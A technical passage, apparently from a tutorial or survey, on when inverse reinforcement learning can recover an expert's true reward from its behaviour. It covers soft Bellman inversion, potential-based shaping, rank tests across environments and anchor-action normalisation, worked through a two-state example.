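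A state that never appears in the data adds nothing to the loss, so its logits come from initialisation and from what the network has learned on other states. Cao and colleagues point out that an expert with an entropy bonus eventually visits every state, as long as every state can be reached from every other. Simple counts then recover both the expert's policy and the transition law. A deterministic expert who starts in B and always stays there never visits A, but the implied reward for moving from B still depends on the logits in A. Raising both of A's logits by 1 lowers that reward by 0.9. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* rules out such cases by assuming that every action has positive probability and that the sampled states include those the recorded actions lead to.

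### Experts whose mistakes follow another pattern

Even with good coverage and calibrated probabilities, the expert may not be a Boltzmann expert. The action probabilities cannot show whether it is, because under the entropy-bonus model every policy that takes all actions with positive probability is optimal for some reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the reward computed for another kind of expert is still well defined but may not be the one the expert was pursuing.

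Suppose an expert knows the best action in every state but picks an action at random on 10% of steps. This expert makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, whereas a Boltzmann expert makes serious ones less often. With two actions, the expert takes the best one 95% of the time, so the logit gap is log 19 = 2.94 in every state. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 produces the same logits from a perfect expert, and they imply the same rewards of 0.25 and −2.70.

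The hard implied reward still has the correct optimal policy if the expert's most frequent action, which has the highest logit, is the best one in every state. At the fork, the agent with an entropy bonus fails this condition because it usually goes left. For this reason, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) excludes maximal causal entropy policies from those that the Boltzmann-rational model can tolerate. It also excludes deterministic optimal policies, because they give some actions probability zero.

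Recovering a reward that gets more than the optimal policy right is harder. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in a reward with a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild departures from the assumed model can cause very large errors. The logarithm in the cross-entropy minimiser suggests one way this can happen. If the probability of a rare action falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, behaviour hardly changes, but the action's logit drops by 6.9 relative to the others, and its implied reward drops with it.

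Some misfit is almost certain when the expert is human. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differs detectably from data simulated from the standard models. Learning the model of the expert together with the reward does not solve this, because a single data set cannot determine both, even with a preference for the combination that is simplest overall (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018, cited by Skalse and Abate).

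## How many rewards fit the same behaviour

Each table of logits has one implied reward, but many tables produce the same behaviour. How many rewards fit an expert's behaviour therefore depends on whether the analyst knows only which action the expert prefers in each state, or also how often the expert takes each action.

### Inequalities from a greedy policy

An expert who always takes the best action shows only that no other action is better. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a reward that depends only on the state to make a given policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition from the Bellman equation.

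With such a reward, every action in a state earns the same immediate amount, so one action can beat another only by leading to better next states. Let V be the vector of state values under the expert's policy, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and P_a the matrix for taking action a in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when P_π V ≥ P_a V in every state, for every action a. Since V = R + γP_π V, we can write V as (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition becomes

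(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

If the expert in the two-state world always moves in A and stays in B, then V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The inequalities all reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy this, and so do rewards of −50 in A and 3 in B.

Like the zero reward, any constant reward satisfies the condition for every policy, because it gives all states the same value. Requiring strict inequalities excludes constant rewards, but in the example it still allows any reward with R(B) > R(A).

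If the reward can also depend on the action, there are four unknowns, and the expert's policy is optimal when

R(A,stay) ≤ 0.1 R(A,move) + 0.9 R(B,stay)

R(B,move) ≤ 1.9 R(B,stay) − 0.9 R(A,move)

The logits 0, 2, 1 and 0 imply a reward of 1.1 for moving from A and 0.1 for staying in B. With those two rewards fixed, any reward up to 0.2 for staying in A and any reward up to −0.8 for moving from B fits the same behaviour. The implied reward is −1.8 for each of these two actions, but −1,000 would fit equally well.

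It is also easy to construct a reward that singles out a greedy policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward. One such reward gives 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other, so only an agent that copies the expert gets the maximum at every step. Rewards for the expert's action that differ between states can fail to single out its policy, although Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive reward would work. Suppose an agent gets 10 for moving from A to B, 0.1 for staying in B, and 0 for the other two actions. The expert stays in B, but the best policy is to alternate between the states and get 10 on every second step.

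An algorithm that returns a single reward must therefore use some other criterion to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe how Ng and Russell used linear programming to find the reward that most strongly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. The demonstrations do not show that the expert's own reward has this property.

### Potential-based shaping

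Some changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy whatever the transition law. Choose any bounded function c(s), and add c(s) − γc(s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along a path that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are

[c(s₀) − γc(s₁)] + γ[c(s₁) − γc(s₂)] + γ²[c(s₂) − γc(s₃)] + …

Everything cancels except c(s₀), so every plan that starts in s₀ gains the same amount and the ranking of plans does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this change, called potential-based shaping, keeps the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other change apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number may lead to suboptimal policies.

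An analyst who knows the transition law has more information, and in one fixed environment many other changes to the reward preserve the greedy policy. For example, the reward can change from 1 for each step that starts in B to 1 only for staying in B. Shaping cannot produce this change, because keeping both rewards in A unchanged requires c(A) = c(B) = 0. Rescaling cannot produce it either.

If the two buttons swap effects, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. An agent with the first reward goes to B and presses "move" to remain there. An agent with the second earns its reward only by pressing "stay" in B, which now sends it to A, so it keeps alternating between A and B. So even perfect knowledge of a greedy policy doesn't determine the reward up to shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

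### One reward for every value function

Action probabilities provide equations instead of inequalities. For a Boltzmann expert, α log π(a|s) equals the soft advantage Q_soft(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q_soft gives

α log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

The analyst knows the left-hand side if the temperature is known, but neither R nor V on the right. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that V can be anything. Take a policy π that gives every action positive probability, a discount factor below 1, and any function v(s). There is then exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the soft value function:

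R_v(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

No other reward can work, because this is the previous equation solved for R with V = v. It remains to check that an agent with reward R_v really has soft values v. Let V be its actual soft values and g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/α the scaled gap. Inserting R_v into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) g(s′))

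In the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is at most exp(γ max g). The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap cannot be negative. So the gap is zero everywhere, and V = v.

In the two-state world at temperature 1, three choices of v give these rewards:

| v(A) | v(B) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
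| 0 | 0 | −2.127 | −0.127 | −0.313 | −1.313 |
| 2.127 | 1.313 | −1.914 | 0.818 | −0.182 | −1.914 |
| 2.127 | 6.313 | −1.914 | −3.682 | 0.318 | 3.086 |

An agent with any of these rewards moves from A 88.1% of the time and stays in B 73.1% of the time. When v is zero, the reward is the myopic one, α log π. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods based on maximum entropy tacitly make a similar choice. They assume that the probability of a path grows exponentially with its total reward, which amounts to treating the value function as constant and the demonstrator as myopic.

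### Counting the unknowns

With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| unknown entries. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they give |A| − 1 independent equations per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. This leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. A task with 10,000 states and three actions has 30,000 unknown rewards and 20,000 equations, which leaves 10,000 free numbers.

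One of the free numbers is harmless. Raising v by the same k in every state adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, and no behaviour can determine such a constant. The other |S| − 1 describe how much better one state is than another. In the two-state world, v(B) − v(A) is the only unknown that matters. More data from the same environment cannot determine it, but Cao and colleagues show that data from a second, sufficiently different environment or discount factor can.

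The probabilities do determine the difference in total discounted reward between any two plans that start in the same state, because changing v changes both totals by the same amount. For example, in every row of the table, moving from A to B and staying there forever earns 18.3 more than staying in A forever.

The probabilities also rule out both simple rewards that fit the greedy policy. If the expert earned 1 for each step begun in B, its choice would matter only through the next state, so the advantage of reaching B, and therefore the logit gap, would be the same in A and B. If the expert earned 1 only for staying in B, the gap would be larger in B. The actual gaps are 2 in A and 1 in B, so neither reward fits a Boltzmann expert at any temperature.

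### The per-state shift is the missing value function

Given the logits log π(a|s) + c(s) of a classifier that matches the expert, the soft inverse Bellman equation at temperature 1 returns

log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) c(s′)

This is R_v with v = c. At another temperature α, v = αc. The per-state shift therefore sets the value function, which the expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. Reading unadjusted logits as soft action values means accepting whatever value function the classifier's initialisation and training produced.

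Adding a further shift d(s) to the logits changes the implied reward by d(s) − γE[d(s′)], where E is the expectation over the next state. This change is potential-based shaping. The reward given by the hard formula changes by the same amount, because the largest logit in a state also rises by d(s).

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the shaping theorem to agents with an entropy bonus. Combining this result with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, they concluded that shaping is the only change of reward that preserves the soft-optimal policy. Doubling the reward, which preserves an ordinary optimal policy, changes the soft-optimal one because at a fixed temperature the agent then chooses the better actions more often.

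Searching over rewards directly has the same problem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a reward compatible if its soft-optimal policy matches the expert's. It fits one by maximum likelihood with a regulariser, a penalty that can make the answer unique. All compatible rewards give the data the same likelihood, so only the penalty determines which of them is selected. A penalty on the sum of squared rewards would select −1.19 and 0.30 in A, and 0.69 and 0.20 in B. A different penalty would generally select another reward with the same policy.

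*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that one standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when restricted to rewards of the form α log π, is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits the policy by maximum likelihood.

### Adding 5 in one state

Adding 5 to both logits in B changes none of the classifier's probabilities. With γ = 0.9, the hard implied reward changes as follows:

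| State | Action | Shifted logit | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| A | move | 2 | 1.1 | −0.9 × 5 = −4.5 | −3.4 |
| B | stay | 6 | 0.1 | 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | move | 5 | −1.8 | 5 | 3.2 |

Moving from B now has the largest reward, but the greedy policy avoids it because returning from A has a reward of −3.4. Moving from B to A, returning, and then staying in B is worth 3.2 + 0.9 × (−3.4) + 0.81 × 6 = 5, while staying in B throughout is worth 6.

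Read alone, the original table suggests that the expert likes going to B and dislikes leaving, while the new one suggests the opposite. Both explain the policy equally well, so neither the sign nor the order of individual implied rewards is evidence of what the expert wants.

### States and actions with probability zero

The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the policy gives every action positive probability. It excludes an expert who never takes one of the available actions, because no finite reward makes such a policy soft-optimal.

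*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as positions and steering angles, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two bounded rewards produce the same distribution over paths exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to state-action pairs that soft-optimal agents encounter with probability zero. These pairs are the same for every reward, because soft-optimal agents give every action positive probability density.

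With finitely many actions, this extra freedom applies only to states the agent cannot reach. If the two-state task always starts in B, the agent cannot be in A at the first step, so its rewards in A at that step can be anything. With continuous actions, the probability of choosing one exact steering angle is zero even in a state the agent often visits, so changing the reward at that single angle does not affect behaviour. The extra freedom disappears if two agents must have the same action densities in every state, including those they never reach, leaving only shaping.

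### When the transitions change

The shift matters once the environment changes, and predicting how the expert would adapt is a main reason to recover a reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique, which holds that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mispredict their new behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies the same difficulty, which arises because many rewards explain an expert's demonstrations but may lead to different policies in a new environment.

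Suppose the "move" button in B stops working, so both buttons leave the agent in B and only their immediate rewards affect its choice there. The classifier's behaviour was identical for the original and shifted rewards, but the two now lead to different choices. The original implied reward gives 0.1 for staying and −1.8 for moving, so its agent presses "stay". The shifted reward gives 0.6 and 3.2, so its agent presses "move". With the soft rewards at temperature 1, the original makes the agent press "stay" 85% of the time, and the shifted one makes it press "move" 94% of the time.

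The reason is that the shaping term was correct only for the old transitions. Write P for the old transition law and P̃ for the new one. Keeping the shifted reward after the change is equivalent, up to harmless shaping in the new environment, to adding

γ Σ_s′ [P̃(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] c(s′)

to the original reward, where c(s) is now the amount added to the logits in state s. This is zero wherever the transitions stay the same. For the broken button, it is 0.9 × (5 − 0) = 4.5, which outweighs the 1.9 by which the original reward favours staying. Any shift that raises B's logits by over 2.11 more than A's reverses the choice. If the classifier keeps a separate logit for each state and action, starting both logits in B at 5 instead of 0 is enough.

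Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers changes of environment because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With that term, the shaping for the broken button would become 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, its total reward would be −1.3, and the agent would stay. The inverse Bellman equation instead averages over the next states and gives one number for each state and action. An analyst would need to know c(s) to update the shaping term, and cannot infer it from the expert's behaviour.

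Recomputing the implied reward with the new transitions appears to resolve the disagreement. For the broken button, the original logits now give 0.1 for staying in B and −0.9 for moving, and the shifted logits give 0.6 and −0.4, so both rewards favour staying.

However, the recomputed reward makes the old policy optimal under any transition law, even when swapping the buttons leaves the clone stuck in A. The soft formula likewise returns the old action probabilities in every environment. A recomputed reward therefore always predicts that the expert will not adapt, which the cloned policy already predicts without any reward.

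## Conditions under which the true reward is recovered

An expert's behaviour does not determine its value function, which an analyst needs to predict how the expert will adapt to a new environment. Knowing the value function up to a constant also gives the reward up to a constant. An analyst can find the value function by observing the expert under a second set of conditions, by restricting the form of the reward, or by learning part of the reward from another source.

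### What every result assumes

The results below assume a Boltzmann expert who takes every action with positive probability. They also assume that the analyst knows the expert's temperature, transition law and discount factor.

If the temperature α is unknown, the analyst can recover only the reward divided by α, because the expert's log-probabilities are advantages divided by α. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, point out that the analyst cannot infer the temperature from choices alone. A wrong temperature still preserves the ranking of policies, so the error matters mainly when the analyst needs the size of the reward.

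Papers differ on how far the results depend on the entropy bonus. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), recovering a reward even up to shaping depends on entropy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) report in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their results hold for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, including entropy. The papers probably differ because some penalties let the expert drop an action altogether. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so an agent rewarded for entropy always gives every action some probability. A penalty on squared probabilities allows an action's probability to be zero. If the expert never takes an action, the analyst learns only an upper limit on that action's reward.

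### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose again that the "move" button in B breaks, so that both buttons leave the agent in B. The original and shifted rewards fit the expert's old behaviour equally well but predict different choices after the breakage. Watching what the expert now chooses therefore provides new information, which is enough to recover the reward in this world.

Let the temperature be 1, and let the expert press "move" in B 73.1% of the time after the breakage. Both buttons now lead to the same place, so the logit gap of 1 in favour of "move" is the difference between their immediate rewards. Before the breakage, the gap was 1 in favour of "stay". The change of 2 is the discounted value that the expert used to lose by going to A:

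0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 2

This gives V(B) − V(A) = 2.22. Up to a constant, the formula for R_v then gives a reward of 0 for both actions in A, 2.04 for staying in B and 3.04 for moving from B. Moving from B now has the highest reward, although it tied for the lowest when we read the unadjusted logits as soft action values. The expert usually stays in B because moving would take it to A, where it earns less.

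A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor could provide the same information. With γ = 0, the expert would compare only immediate rewards, so it would press the two buttons equally often in A and press "move" 73.1% of the time in B.

Cao and colleagues state the general condition. Let the second expert have policy π̃, discount factor γ̃, transition law P̃ and value function ṽ. Both experts have the same reward, so for every state and action

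α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = α log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′)

These are |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values of v and ṽ. Adding a constant to v and a matching constant to ṽ never affects whether the equations hold. If no other change has this property, Cao and colleagues call the two problems value-distinguishing and prove that the shared reward is either unique up to a constant or does not exist, for example because the expert's goals changed between the two observations.

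Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a test that a computer can run before anyone has observed an expert. They put the coefficients of v and ṽ in a matrix with one row for each state and action. The reward is recoverable exactly when the rank of this matrix, meaning its number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1. The signs of the last two columns do not affect the rank. For the broken button the matrix is

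| State and action | v(A) | v(B) | ṽ(A) | ṽ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, move | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B, move | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The third row is 10 times the first minus 9 times the second, so the first three rows have rank 2. The broken button changes only the fourth row, which raises the rank to 3, or 2 × 2 − 1. If the button still worked, the fourth row would be −0.9, 1, −0.9 and 1, and the rank would stay at 2.

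Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares when they changed either the discount factor or how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square.

Estimating the transition probabilities makes the test less reliable, because tiny errors can raise the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from dropping in rank again. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the condition is certain to hold when this value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. The value for the broken button is about 0.139, so the condition is certain to hold if ε is below about 0.077.

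Even if the condition holds, the estimate can be poor when the two sets of conditions are similar. In the two-state world with working buttons, suppose the analyst observes experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0. Solving for the values then multiplies errors in the experts' log-probabilities, measured by the length of the error vector, by at most about 1.2. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it can multiply them by as much as 134.

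An expert who always takes the best action gives less information in each environment. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh (2016), who let the analyst choose the environments and recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and an added constant.

### Parts of the state the expert cannot influence

More environments do not help recover the true reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the expert does. Suppose the weather in the two-state world is sunny or rainy, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. Adding 5 to the reward for every rainy step increases the expected total reward of every plan by the same amount, so the expert behaves as before. A climate with more rain changes that amount, but it is still the same for every plan.

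Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that the full reward then cannot be recovered, however many experts are observed. Their examples are customer demand and stock prices. An exogenous variable can still affect the rest of the state, as rain might make a road slippery. The expert's behaviour may then reveal how much the expert dislikes slipping, but it cannot reveal how much the expert dislikes rain itself.

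The colour of the square under a robot can also be exogenous, though less obviously. If the robot must move to a neighbouring square of a chequerboard at every step, and the board wraps round at its edges, the colour alternates whatever the robot does, so nobody can learn from its behaviour whether it prefers white squares. In Rolland and colleagues' grid, an agent that pushes against the edge stays where it is, so it can control which colour it is on later.

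A partly known reward can be enough to predict behaviour in a new environment. If the new climate leaves the weather outside the expert's control, the unknown reward for rain has no effect on behaviour there either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this case, which checks whether observing an expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward further. If it would not, every reward that fits the old observations leads to optimal behaviour there.

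They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The true reward could never be recovered, and after four experts with different wind distributions, a fifth added no information. Even so, an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new wind distribution. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that transfer to new transition laws requires recovering the reward up to a constant. The two results are compatible if this stricter requirement is for transfer to arbitrary laws, while the rank test concerns one particular law.

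Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can remove the remaining freedom. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies exogenously. With 400 states, two versions of the model gave a rank of 552, below the required 799. They then assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. An extended matrix for the value functions and the three weights had full rank, 803, so the weights were determined exactly. No constant was left undetermined because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state and action. The result depends on having chosen the right features.

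### Rewards that depend only on the state

If an expert's reward does not depend on the action, the expert prefers one action to another only because of the state each leads to. The action probabilities then show how the values of those next states differ.

Suppose the logit for staying in B is 2 instead of 1, so that in both states the action leading to B has a logit 2 higher than the other action. At temperature 1, V(B) − V(A) is then 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22. The formula for R_v gives both actions in a state the same reward, which is 2.22 higher in B than in A, so one expert in one environment is enough to recover the difference in reward between the states.

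With the original logits, the gap in A implies a value difference of 2.22, while the gap in B implies 1.11. No state-only reward fits both, so a failure of the assumption can be detected. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when a single value function explains all the gaps. When none does, they suggest choosing the value function by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. In the example, this gives a value difference of 1.67 and, in both states, a reward 0.5 higher for moving than for staying. However, the expert's behaviour gives no reason to think that its reward depends on the action as little as possible.

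The state-only assumption can also fail without visibly conflicting with the data. For example, the true rewards could be 0 for staying in A, 1 for moving from A, 3 for staying in B and 2 for moving from B. Equivalently, the expert earns 2 for each step it begins in B, plus 1 for each action that leads to B. At γ = 0.9 and temperature 1, the expert's logit gaps in A and B are equal, so a state-only reward fits perfectly even though the true reward also depends on the action. To trust the recovered reward, the analyst needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the true reward depends only on the state.

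Even when the assumption is true, the expert's choices must connect all the states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them. The expert's choice in that earlier state reveals the difference between their values. Links can form chains, so if A is linked to B and B to C, the analyst can also compare A with C. With deterministic transitions, the reward is recoverable exactly when such chains connect every pair of states. On the chequerboard, every move leads to a square of the opposite colour, so no chain connects a white square to a black one.

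With random transitions, chains of links are not enough to recover the reward. For example, if only one action is available and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that the chains again determine whether the reward can be recovered if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. Fu, Luo and Levine gave a similar result in 2018, but Cao and colleagues found that it did not state the role of the actions precisely and that, on some readings, its conditions were too weak.

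Rolland and colleagues note that recovering a state-only reward from one expert requires the same condition as recovering a general reward from experts with two different discount factors. The differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must have rank |S| − 1. The chequerboard does not meet this condition, so observing both a patient and an impatient robot is not enough to recover the reward there either.

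### The same reward over a fixed number of steps

When a task ends after a known number of steps, the expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches. If the reward stays the same throughout, these changes can provide the information that would otherwise come from a second discount factor.

Suppose the expert in the two-state world earns 1 for each step it begins in B, the temperature is 1, and nothing has value after the last step. At the last step, the expert presses the buttons equally often because neither affects its reward. One step earlier, reaching B is worth 0.9 more than reaching A, so the expert moves from A to B 71% of the time. If a step in B earned 2 more than a step in A, the expert would make that move 86% of the time. In general, we can infer how the actions' immediate rewards differ within each state from the expert's choices at the last step, then use its choices one step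 earlier to compare the two states.

Cao and colleagues give two conditions for an expert who always starts in the same state. First, for every state, some plan can put the expert there exactly when the last step begins. Second, the expert's possible plans differ enough in how much discounted time the expert spends in each state. With deterministic transitions, both conditions hold if the expert can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. Two steps are therefore enough in the two-state world. Kim and colleagues published a closely related result for deterministic problems in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and a known reward at the end.

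The chequerboard fails here too, because a robot that starts on white can be on only one colour at the last step. Other worlds where the agent can't stay put can succeed with longer horizons. Cao and colleagues give an example in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The agent can return to A in either two or three steps, so its position doesn't follow a fixed cycle, and a horizon of seven steps is enough.

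If the reward can change over time, each step has its own free value function, and the end of the task no longer resolves the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by adding assumptions, such as that the reward changes as few times as possible.

The analyst also needs to know how the expert's policy changes over time. A classifier whose only input is the state gives the same probabilities at every step. In the two-state world, an analyst might treat these probabilities as the policy of an expert with a fixed horizon, a reward that doesn't change over time and no reward at the end. The only reward that fits would then be the myopic one, α log π, up to a constant. The analyst can avoid this error by recording the number of steps left and giving it to the classifier.

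### A known reward for one action

Economists have long handled the free value function by fixing the reward of one action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists predict the effects of new policies by estimating preferences from people's decisions over time. For example, Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little, so there is little data on how buyers would respond to lower ones. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives.

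These economic models add Gumbel shocks to the payoffs instead of an entropy bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the temperature is 1, so results about rewards in one field apply in the other.

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the difference between two actions' values can be computed from the log-odds of observed choices between them. If the analyst knows the value of one action in a state, they can then calculate the values of the others. Kang traces the assumption that the analyst knows the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state to an identification result by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In a model of shopping, the anchor is often buying nothing, with a reward of zero.

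An anchor works because it provides one equation for every state, and there is one free value for every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise it to a known average reward. Choose a reference policy μ(a|s), and suppose that the analyst knows

g(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) R(s,a)

An anchor action is the special case in which μ always takes that action. Nobody has to follow μ in practice, since it is only used to average the rewards.

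To find the reward, write u(s,a) for α log π(a|s) and average the formula for R_v over μ. Moving v to the left-hand side gives

−v(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) [u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) (−v(s′))]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that follows μ and receives the reward u − g. Since γ is below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution. We can call this solution V^μ, so that v = −V^μ. The corresponding action value is

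Q^μ(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^μ(s′)

Substituting −V^μ for v in the formula for R_v gives

R(s,a) = g(s) + Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s)

The recovered reward is the known average, g, plus the advantage of the action over following μ. It has no undetermined constant because g fixes its level. The calculation contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, so it only requires evaluating a fixed policy. Van der Laan and colleagues use this property in their estimation procedure, GenPQR.

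In the two-state world with the original logits, let staying have a reward of 0 in both states. Then μ always stays, g is 0, and the temperature is 1. Under the reward log π, staying in A forever is worth −2.127/(1 − 0.9) = −21.269, and staying in B forever is worth −3.133. Moving once and then staying in the other state forever is worth the log-probability of moving plus 0.9 times the value of staying in that other state.

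| State | Action | log π | Q^μ | V^μ | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −2.127 | −21.269 | −21.269 | 0 |
| A | move | −0.127 | −2.946 | −21.269 | 18.32 |
| B | stay | −0.313 | −3.133 | −3.133 | 0 |
| B | move | −1.313 | −20.456 | −3.133 | −17.32 |

The reward for moving is therefore 18.32 in A and −17.32 in B. These rewards are much larger in magnitude than the logits because the value function must offset a small difference at every future step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same logits and anchor would give 3.81 and −2.81, so the result also depends heavily on the discount factor assumed for the expert.

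### When the known reward is wrong

A normalisation can be wrong without reducing the fit to the expert's behaviour. Suppose the true rewards are those found with the broken button: 0 for both actions in A, 2.04 for staying in B and 3.04 for moving from B. An analyst who assumes that staying has reward 0 everywhere is right about A but off by 2.04 in B. The formula then gives a reward of 18.32 for moving from A, although the true reward is 0, and −17.32 for moving from B, although the true reward is 3.04.

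Both sets of rewards predict the expert's current choices perfectly. But when the "move" button in B breaks, the true rewards lead the expert to press it 73% of the time, while the incorrect rewards predict about three presses in 100 million choices.

Let e(s) be the error in g(s), and let E(s) be the expected discounted sum of these errors along the path of an agent that starts in s and follows μ. The error in the recovered reward is then E(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) E(s′), which has the form of a potential-based shaping term. If e is the same in every state, the recovered reward differs from the true reward only by that constant. Otherwise, the largest error in the reward can be up to (1+γ)/(1−γ) times the largest error in g, which is 19 times for γ = 0.9 and 199 times for γ = 0.99.

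The anchor's reward therefore does not have to be zero, but the analyst must know how it differs between states. Assumptions about these differences can be hard to justify, even for an option that looks neutral. Buying no coffee may have little effect on someone with a full cupboard, but someone with an empty cupboard has to go without. If a model gives both people a reward of zero for buying nothing, it assigns the difference to other actions and future states.

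Measurements of the reward can sometimes replace the assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues consider a second data set that records states and noisy reward measurements but not actions. It is collected while people follow the same policy as in the main data. The average measurement in each state estimates g(s) when μ is the expert's own policy. The two data sets together determine the reward, though neither is enough alone.

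The normalisation does not matter for comparing policies under the current environment and discount factor, because every reward that explains the expert's behaviour gives the same comparisons. The conditions in the table matter when the environment or discount factor changes, or when the analyst wants to study the reward itself. Every row assumes a Boltzmann expert who takes all actions, and a known temperature, transition law and discount factor.

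| Condition | What is recovered | What else must be known |
|---|---|---|
| One expert in one environment | The reward up to potential-based shaping | Nothing |
| Two environments or discount factors that pass the rank test | The reward up to a constant | Both policies, transition laws and discount factors, and that the reward is the same |
| Several environments that fail the rank test but pass the second test for a new environment | Optimal behaviour in that environment | The new transition law and discount factor, and that the reward is the same |
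| Two environments and a reward built from known features, if the extended matrix has the required rank | The reward exactly, or up to a constant if the features can add up to one | The features, and that the reward depends on nothing else |
| Reward that depends only on the state, with enough variation in where actions lead | The reward up to a constant | That actions have no costs or benefits of their own |
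| Constant reward over a fixed number of steps, with sufficiently varied paths | The reward up to a constant | The policy at each step, the horizon and any reward at the end |
| Known reward for one action, or known average reward under a reference policy | The reward exactly | That reward or average in every state |

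## Computing a reward from a trained classifier

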